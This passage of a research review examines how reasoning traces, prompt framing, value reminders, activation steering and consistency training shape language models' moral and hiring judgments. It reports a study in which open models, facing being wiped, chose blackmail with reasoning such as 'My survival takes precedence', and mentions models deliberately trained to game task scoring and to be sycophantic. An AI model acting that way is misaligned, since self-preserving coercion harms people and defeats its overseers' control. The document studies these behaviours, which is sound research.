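### Adding and removing reasons

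Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into reasoning traces as if the model had written it. They asked three open models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and each list had an item that nearly always appeared. The inserted text was an instruction to avoid that item, with either an absurd reason (Einstein is human, and the model hates humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). The table shows how often the item still appeared.

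| Model | Nothing inserted | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

So text in a trace can control the answer, but the models seem to have followed it as an instruction rather than weighed it as a consideration. If they had weighed the reasons, the plausible ones should have been more effective than the absurd ones, and in two of the three models they were less effective. The absurd versions were also blunter, with phrases such as "NO Einstein".

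*MoReBench* (2025) replaced a model's trace on moral dilemmas with one written by a human expert, which argued either for or against the model's original choice. The researchers conclude that a trace's content can materially influence the action a model chooses. But an expert's complete argument may also make the conclusion it supports obvious, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one reason.

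Resampling, the method described earlier of finishing a trace many times from a chosen point, does that better. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Thought Branches* to compare decisions with and without a particular sentence. After a sentence is removed, the model may write the same thing again, so *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning steps in mathematics, compares the original only with replacements that mean something different. A deleted idea can also return later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it stayed out of the whole trace.

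One study used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant. When four open models chose blackmail, their reasoning traces included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these statements hardly changed the decisions. The KL divergence between the distributions of decisions with and without them was 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means the distributions are identical. For an evenly split choice between two options, 0.003 would be a shift of about 4 percentage points.

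Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, had more influence, but they are closer to decisions than to reasons. The statements about survival seem mostly to have accompanied the blackmail rather than caused it, even though they look like the value behind it.

Macar and colleagues also added sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other traces had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model produced when resampled at the same point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. Handwritten sentences often clashed with the text around them, and the model ignored or quickly overwrote them.

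The account is about reasons a model might generate itself, so tests that insert an experimenter's sentence into its reasoning can be hard to interpret. The sentence can fail to change the answer because the reason has no force, or because the model would never have written it there. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) avoids inserting sentences by slightly changing the numbers in a reasoning step, but that only works for problems with numbers in them.

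### From the prompt to the reasons to the answer

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues comes closest to testing both claims together. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The résumé stayed the same, but the name changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The researchers picked eight versions of the task on which the model's answers varied (46% "yes" on average) and generated 500 traces for each version and name.

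They grouped similar sentences into clusters and resampled the model from each sentence. The effect of a cluster $C$ is the average change in the chance of "yes" when one of its sentences appears:

$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - P(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\big]$$

The formula distinguishes sentences that influence the answer from those that only state it. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but that sentence had a very small effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Comments that the candidate was overqualified, however, made the model more likely to answer "no".

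The names changed which sentences appeared. Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common for the Black woman than for the white man, although the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between the two candidates.

In the account's formula, most of the name's effect seems to have come through $P(S \mid x)$, the chance that particular considerations come up. The name made some reasons to hire or reject a candidate more likely to appear, though it was not itself a reason. When the researchers resampled sentences giving reasons like these, the decision changed.

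But the 77.5% figure is rough. The effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, and all eight results came from one small model on cases where it was undecided. The regression also used only whether each cluster was present, so a cluster of sentences that nearly state the verdict would appear to explain almost everything. And the name could have given the model an internal leaning that its sentences merely expressed. Moving half-finished traces from one candidate's prompt to the other's could test this by showing whether the decision follows the trace or the name.

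### Influences that the trace leaves out

The candidate's ethnicity and gender almost never appear in traces as reasons for such decisions. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, which these traces do not. But the reasons in an unfaithful trace may still affect the answer, even if the trace omits why those reasons came up.

Macar and colleagues tested this with factual multiple-choice questions. They added a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and collected 40 traces in which a model gave that answer without mentioning the professor. They then moved growing portions of each trace into a prompt with no hint. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and this rate usually didn't jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait", a word that often precedes second thoughts, 30% less often when the prompt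 included the hint.

A frame could influence answers to moral questions in the same way, by affecting many small choices about what to mention and when to reconsider. Anyone looking for one decisive reason in each trace would then underestimate the frame's influence.

Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its trace. When Hao and colleagues asked why an item was missing from a list, the models acknowledged the absurd reason in 1 to 18% of cases and the plausible one in 14 to 71%. Otherwise they gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

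### Does the first reason count for more?

Averaging ignores the order of considerations, but order matters in query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007. According to the theory, people judge what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions, and answering the early ones makes it harder to recall answers to the later ones.

They used the theory to explain why people who own a mug typically demand at least twice as much to sell it as other people would accept in place of a mug. Owners think first about the mug's merits, while the others think first about what they could do with the money. Changing the order of the questions could eliminate the difference.

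Forgetting is unlikely to make the order of reasons matter for a model, because the reasons it has written stay in its context. Order could still matter if each reason makes similar ones more likely. Suppose a model writes three reasons and sides with the majority. The first is equally likely to concern harm or free speech, and each later reason has a 90% chance of supporting the same side as the one before. The model's answer then matches the first reason 91% of the time, compared with 75% if the reasons were independent, even though all three count equally.

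A correlation would not reveal this advantage, because the last reason would also match the verdict 91% of the time. The difference appears only when someone intervenes on the reasons. Forcing the first reason to be about harm would raise the chance of removal from 50% to 91%, while doing the same to the last reason would raise it only to 55%.

There is little evidence on this from models. The gradual build-up in the professor experiment suggests that the first few sentences did not decide the answer, but those questions were factual. Blumer and colleagues had their second model list the factors in the order they appeared, so their data could show whether early factors predict choices better than later ones, but not whether the early factors cause those choices. A closer parallel to the mug experiment would be to ask the model for reasons to remove a post before reasons to keep it, and to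 reverse the order in half of the runs. Even then, the order might suggest which side the user favours.

### Does thinking first make answers steadier?

Reasoning can make a model agree with itself more often on one wording while making it disagree more between wordings. Here is a hypothetical case:

| | "Remove", plain wording | "Remove", "unsafe" wording | Same answer to one wording twice | Same answer to both wordings |
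|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 40% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| With reasoning | 10% | 90% | 82% | 18% |

This can happen if reasoning draws more considerations from a mix that the wording has already skewed, as in the earlier calculation with nine draws.

#### Repeats and paraphrases

Some evidence suggests that a model answers more consistently when it reasons first. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to answer as an American adult and choose which of two fictional people's lives it would prefer. Its first and second answers to the same pairs correlated at 0.83 when it answered immediately and 0.88 when it reasoned first. If each option is chosen half the time, the two answers matched in about 92% of cases without reasoning and 94% with it.

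Reasoning made the answers steadier, but it also changed the trade-offs behind them. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued a longer life about 44% more than people did. With reasoning, the figure rose to about 126%, although both estimates are imprecise. Perhaps this is because an age at death is easier to cite in a reasoning trace than the general feel of a life story.

Reasoning had little room to make models more consistent across paraphrases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models on ten pairs of paraphrased moral scenarios, with reasoning on and off. In both modes, every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs. Two models dropped from ten matching pairs to nine when they reasoned.

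The same study changed the demographic details of the people in ten other scenarios. With reasoning, the number of scenarios where those details affected the verdict fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5. It was one either way for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning may help a model identify irrelevant details, but the decreases were only one or two scenarios.

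#### Framings and tasks

Reasoning looks less helpful when the context affects which reasons seem relevant. Trhlik and colleagues repeated their utility experiment on Qwen3 30B without reasoning. Twenty of the 50 outcomes moved at least five places in the ranking between tasks such as a news article and a Reddit post, compared with 29 when the model reasoned. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of the task but doesn't create it. However, reasoning reduced the number of significant differences between tasks for Llama 3.3 70B, so it is hard to generalise.

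Framing had more effect on the small models that Hwang and colleagues tested when the models gave a rationale before deciding. But writing reasons may just have made their decisions noisier. If so, neutral paraphrases would also have changed their decisions more often with a rationale than without one.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether a sad or angry context makes a model more receptive to matching arguments. It presented the same policies with reasons chosen to evoke either sadness, such as elderly people without heating, or anger. If the emotion works by making related reasons salient, sad appeals should do best in a sad context and angry appeals in an angry one. Instead, Qwen3 supported policies more in a sad context whichever reasons they came with, even when it reasoned before answering. So the salience of matching reasons doesn't explain the emotion's effect.

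In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), emotional stories had no significant effect on the decisions of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, though the margins of error were about 10 percentage points. The decisions followed explicit rules, which left less room for competing considerations.

#### People who explain themselves

Zaller and Feldman's stop-and-think probes did not make people's answers steadier, and a recent experiment with an AI interviewer gives a similar result. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, asked 2,243 Americans about tariffs and about legal status for undocumented immigrants. They assigned people at random to five groups:

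- a multiple-choice question on each issue
- the same questions, each followed by a fixed "why?"
- the same questions, each followed by an AI interview
- an AI interview on each issue, followed by the multiple-choice question
- AI interviews only

The interviewer asked for specific reasons and was supposed to ask at most three follow-up questions. Near the end of the survey, everyone answered the multiple-choice questions, which most people had already answered once.

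People who were interviewed gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs than those who got the fixed "why?". But people interviewed between their two answers changed their answer more often than those who gave no reasons, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. The fixed question increased changes by 6 points on immigration and 3 on tariffs, though the tariff increase could be chance.

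People who changed their answers may have moved to a new position that they would have kept, since they gave the first answer before discussing their reasons and the second after. The changes therefore don't necessarily mean that thinking makes answers less repeatable. People who were interviewed first are a better guide to repeatability, because they gave both answers after discussing their reasons. Austin and colleagues do not report a similar rise in changes for them. Being interviewed first shifted initial answers on immigration towards greater support, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, but did not shift those on tariffs.

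People who explained themselves to the AI after answering also became slightly more extreme, by about 0.06 points on immigration and 0.05 on tariffs. If people simply averaged their considerations, drawing on more of them should make their answers less extreme. Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour one side. Score the answer 1 if the considerations sampled all favour the same side, and 0, the midpoint, if they split evenly. An answer based on one consideration always scores 1, while answers based on five have a mean score of 0.63.

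If the extra reasons were a fair sample of what people had in mind, they should therefore have made people more moderate. But people who had just chosen a side may have looked mainly for reasons to support it. A model that reasons before answering hasn't publicly committed to a side, but it could do something similar if it states a verdict early in its reasoning and then argues for it.

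## Can priming steady a model's answers?

A model that reasons first still picks its own reasons, and the wording of the prompt can influence which ones it picks. A developer can instead add the same text to every prompt, however the user words the question. If the question is whether moderators should remove a post, the added text could be any of these:

- balanced reasons, such as a point about harm and an equally strong one about free speech
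- a reminder of a principle, such as the site's commitment to open argument
- a ranked list of values, with safety first, free expression second, and so on
- a warning about framing, which tells the model to disregard slanted descriptions

The last three also tell the model what to do. It may simply obey, which needs no change in salience. Leaving obedience aside, the strict versions of the three accounts predict the following:

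| Added text | Consideration-sampling account | Trait account | Simulator account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced reasons | Answers to different wordings move closer together | Little change | Little change, unless the text suggests a particular kind of writer |
| Reminder of a principle | Answers to every wording move towards the principle | Little change | Answers move towards those of a character who holds the principle |
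| Ranked list of values | Like a reminder, but weaker for long lists, which bring up reasons on both sides | Little change | Answers follow the list if the model can play someone who holds those values |
| Warning about framing | Little change, because it gives no reason to take a side | Less error around the same average | Answers move towards those of a careful, neutral character |

Balanced reasons are the cleanest test of the consideration-sampling account, and in Zaller's 1990 experiment they made people's answers slightly steadier. But they could also make a model's answers less steady. Suppose a model bases each answer on one consideration, and the added reasons, split evenly between the sides, make up half of the considerations it draws from. If two wordings originally produced "remove" 80% and 20% of the time, the figures become 65% and 35%, so the gap halves. If the original figures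 were 95% and 85%, they become 72.5% and 67.5%. The gap halves again, but a model that clearly favoured removal now looks divided and contradicts itself more often when asked twice.

### Reminders and warnings

Hwang and colleagues tried several ways to stop small models from changing their decisions when a scenario was reframed. These included a general reminder in the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) to decide by their values, and an instruction to evaluate the options objectively. The table shows how often decisions changed, averaged over three kinds of framing. The last row is their own method, VALIGN, which also alters the model's internal activity.

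| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Value reminder in the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Instruction to be objective | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

The reminder clearly helped two of the models when it was in the system prompt. It made Llama and Mistral slightly less steady when it was at the start or end of the user's message, and helped Qwen by only 3 to 5 points. If the reminder worked by making values salient, its position shouldn't matter this much. Models may instead give more weight to system prompts.

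The reminder also barely reduced the strongest framing effects. Hwang and colleagues separated changed decisions by whether the model's answer probabilities had shifted a lot or a little. For Qwen, changes with a small shift fell from 9.2% of cases to 0.5%, while changes with a large shift fell only from 23.1% to 21.5%. Llama showed the same pattern. The reminder seems mainly to have prevented changes in decisions where the model was almost evenly split between answers.

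The figures for the objectivity instruction are hard to interpret. The answers differed roughly half the time, as two unrelated answers to a two-option question would. Hwang and colleagues say that such prompts also shifted the models' basic answers, so the figures are a poor measure of whether a warning protects against framing.

### Ranked lists of values

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether a model's own priorities could guide its choices. They compared two rankings of 16 values for each of 24 models. The *stated* ranking came from asking the model which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority. The *revealed* ranking came from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas that an AI system might face. Each choice counted as a win for the values supporting the chosen action over those supporting the other.

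When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the match between the rankings varied widely. It generally improved when the researchers let models answer "equal" or "depends" when stating their preferences and left those answers out of the ranking. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The models answered at temperature 0, which hides how weak a preference is, so removing weak preferences should make the ranking more reliable.

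Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too had the opposite effect, and the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. These models gave neutral answers so often that their few remaining choices provided little basis for a ranking. So the match between what a model says and what it chooses depends heavily on when it may decline to choose.

Mahajan and colleagues next put each model's stated ranking of values in its system prompt and told it to follow the order strictly. A few small models matched their rankings better, but many others, including the Claude models, matched them worse. This weakens the case for value reminders, since the models were being reminded of their own values.

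There are two reasons to interpret this result cautiously. First, the models had given neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about their priorities, so the strict order in the prompt implied far more certainty than they had shown. Second, even a model that followed the instructions perfectly might not reveal the same ranking it was given. The instructions told the model to find the highest-ranked value on each side and choose the side whose value ranked higher. If privacy came last on the list but usually supported the same action as truthfulness, which came first, privacy would usually be on the chosen side and end up near the top of the revealed ranking.

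*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025) describes an earlier, more successful attempt, in which Liu and colleagues put detailed value orderings in system prompts. Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, quotes a 14% improvement in alignment with a target ranking from that paper. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the gain was about 23% for a set of three values and only 4% for a set of six.

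This and the failure at 16 values suggest that longer lists work less well, as the consideration-sampling account predicts. But a long strict ranking is also harder to apply, regardless of which considerations it makes salient. The two studies also used different values, and Liu and colleagues measured movement towards a target while Mahajan and colleagues measured agreement with the model's own ranking. Nottingham complains that very short lists leave little to measure, and three values can indeed be ranked in only six ways.

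### Making the model consider the other framing

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, have the model write the opposite framing itself. One of their questions describes a man and a woman who stay behind after a party. It asks either who was acting calmly or who was acting irrationally, and the story doesn't say. The method changes only the prompts and calls the model four times:

1. The model answers the question.
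2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing, for example by replacing "irrationally" with "calmly".
3. It reads both versions and writes a guideline for answering them consistently and without stereotypes.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

Lim and colleagues measured how much more a model relied on stereotypes under one framing than the other. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced this gap by an average of 92% on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and reduced overall bias by 93%. Prompts that told models to treat groups equally, reason first or revise their answers also narrowed the gap on BBQ, but by less than DeFrame did.

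The results were more mixed for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve or reject an insurance claim. The researchers used log-odds to compare how favourably a model treated women and men under each framing. DeFrame cut the gap between framings from 0.78 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B, but it rose from 0.04 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Much of the improvement may be possible without the second framing. On questions about disability, Llama 3.1 8B's gap fell from 12.3 points to 2.1 when the researchers just asked it to revise its answer without bias, and to 0.2 with the full method. On questions about race, the gap fell from 6.0 points to 1.0 with the simple request and to 0.8 with the full method.

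DeFrame also nearly gives the model the answer. Its third-step prompt tells the model to require a reply such as "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. Lim and colleagues used only BBQ questions with insufficient evidence, so "unknown" was always correct. BBQ also has questions in which the story identifies the person, and those would show whether the model still answers when it should. On a contested moral question, the same advice might make the model consistently refuse to take a side.

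### Changing the model's internal activity

VALIGN combines a prompt with changes to the model's internal activity, but it leaves the parameters alone. It works in three stages:

1. The researchers ask the model what values it uses to make decisions and record its activity at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. After some cleaning, this gives a direction $w$ that is supposed to represent the model's values.
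2. They compare the activity for framed and unframed versions of many scenarios and find the four directions, $v_1$ to $v_4$, along which framing changes it most. This stage uses two kinds of framing: vivid descriptions, and descriptions that stress either short-term or long-term consequences.
3. When the model makes a decision, they add some of $w$ to its activity $h$ and remove the four framing directions:

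$$h^* = h + \alpha w, \qquad h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4}(h^* \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The system prompt also tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and "let your core values guide your judgment". The prompt names no particular value, so it gives no reason to prefer either option.

As the earlier table shows, VALIGN made all three models steadier. For Qwen, though, it did barely better than the value reminder alone (21.1% against 22.0%), so changing the activity may have added little. Changing the activity mattered more for Llama. When descriptions stressed short-term or long-term consequences, adding the value direction without removing the framing directions raised the share of changed decisions from 30.2% with no intervention to 45.6%, while the full method lowered it to 13.3%.

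VALIGN sometimes made decisions steadier but less accurate. Hwang and colleagues tested it on reframed scenarios about conflicting obligations, such as a judge's duties at work and at home. With VALIGN, Qwen's accuracy rose by 1 to 17 points under all three kinds of framing. But accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points for Llama, the model whose decisions VALIGN had steadied most. Mistral's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 42.1% when the descriptions favoured particular values.

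Another possibility is that, with VALIGN, Llama always chose the same letter on medical triage questions. Its accuracy was exactly 50.0% under both kinds of framing tested. The benchmark includes every question with the option labels both ways round, so a model that always chose the same letter would score 50% and never change its decision. Researchers could check this by counting how often Llama chose each letter.

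### Training models to be consistent

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) concludes that current alignment techniques do not produce stable stances, because a model's verdict can depend on whether it is asked "should they?" or "should they not?" Developers can also address this by changing the model's parameters through consistency training, which rewards or teaches similar answers to related prompts.

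Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested two methods that pair a plain prompt with a version containing a cue that might bias the model, such as a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. The first method trains the model to answer the version with the cue as it answered the plain one. The other makes the model's internal activity match on the two prompts.

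The researchers applied both methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Gaming of task scoring fell by 49 to 55 percentage points. But models that agreed with users' wrong answers did so 10 to 19 percentage points more often afterwards, although the smaller increase could be due to chance.

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to a biased prompt as it gives to the plain one, including any fault in that answer. Africa and Mani point out that an earlier study used ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were usually sound. Their own models were already sycophantic. Consistency training can therefore remove a fault that only the biased wording triggers, but it may strengthen one that appears with both wordings.

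Some methods don't need a plain version of the prompt. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a model when its answers to paraphrases of a factual question are similar. The researchers checked accuracy separately to make sure the model wasn't just giving generic answers. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) recommends training for correctness alongside consistency, because a model could be perfectly consistent by replying "it depends" to every question.

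*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's stated rules predict its behaviour, which is close to the match Mahajan and colleagues wanted. If a model says it refuses a certain request but then complies, the training can make it either refuse or relax the rule. Either change removes the inconsistency, and the consistency score doesn't favour the better one.

#### Better arguments, steadier verdicts

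In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) studied moral judgments using 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A small Gemma 4 model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism. It wrote eight arguments from each perspective, then judged those eight against each other in pairs. Training rewarded the winning arguments. It did not directly reward consistent verdicts, but an argument beat another only if the model preferred it whichever one it read first.

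The table compares the original model, the trained model, and the original model with four chosen examples in its prompt.

| | Original | Trained | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

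Training halved the number of reversed verdicts but did not improve any of the other measures. The examples, which changed only the prompt, made verdicts even steadier and made the model side with the narrator less often, but they also made it accept the user's framing far more often. Arbitrary examples also reduced reversals, to 4.3%, but did not make the model less likely to side with the narrator.

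Even the consistency was specific to one task. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the trained model judge other people's arguments, its preference followed the order of presentation in 38.5% of pairs, up from about 30% before training. Its accuracy did not change on the pairs it could resolve both before and after training.

### Agreement can rise for the wrong reason

A prime can make answers agree by pushing them all the same way. Suppose a model recommends removing a post 70% of the time when the prompt stresses harm and 30% of the time when it stresses free speech. A reminder about harm multiplies the odds of "remove" by nine under both wordings, so the rates rise to about 95% and 79%. A reminder about free speech divides the odds by nine, so the rates fall to about 21% and 5%. A third prime favours neither side but halves the effect of the wording on the log-odds scale, so the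 rates become about 60% and 40%.

| Prime | "Remove", harm wording | "Remove", free speech wording | Average | Same answer to both wordings | Ratio of the odds between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 50% | 42% | 5.4 |
| Reminder about harm | 95% | 79% | 87% | 77% | 5.4 |
| Reminder about free speech | 21% | 5% | 13% | 77% | 5.4 |
| One that halves the wording's effect | 60% | 40% | 50% | 48% | 2.3 |

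Both reminders raise agreement from 42% to 77%, although one makes the model recommend removal most of the time and the other makes it recommend keeping the post. Neither weakens the framing's effect, which still changes the odds by a factor of 5.4. Agreement rises because the reminders move the rate of recommending removal closer to 0% or 100%, where the same change in odds changes the rate less. The third prime does weaken the framing's effect but raises agreement by only 6 points, so anyone who measured success by agreement would choose one of the reminders.

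Reporting the average and the odds for each wording would expose this, but it would not show which average is right. The original 50% isn't necessarily right, since it depends on the wordings the researchers happened to choose. If a site has adopted a policy that favours free speech, its owners may want the model to move towards that policy. The steadier answers would then be evidence that the model follows the policy, but little evidence of what it favours without the reminder.

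When questions have an answer key, researchers can check accuracy, as Hwang and colleagues did. For contested questions, they could test the same prime on pairs of prompts that differ only in wording and on pairs that differ in a relevant fact. Calling a post "unsafe" instead of "contested" should change the answer very little, but adding that the post reveals someone's home address probably should change it. Both sets of pairs are needed because a prime that made the model ignore both kinds of difference would still do well on the first set.

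It is easy to put a pair in the wrong set. In one of Africa and Mani's training examples, a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. A second version adds that the user will accept significant risks for higher returns, and the training teaches the model to give the same answer to both. That may be wise for an emergency fund, but for most other savings, a willingness to take risks is a good reason to give different advice.
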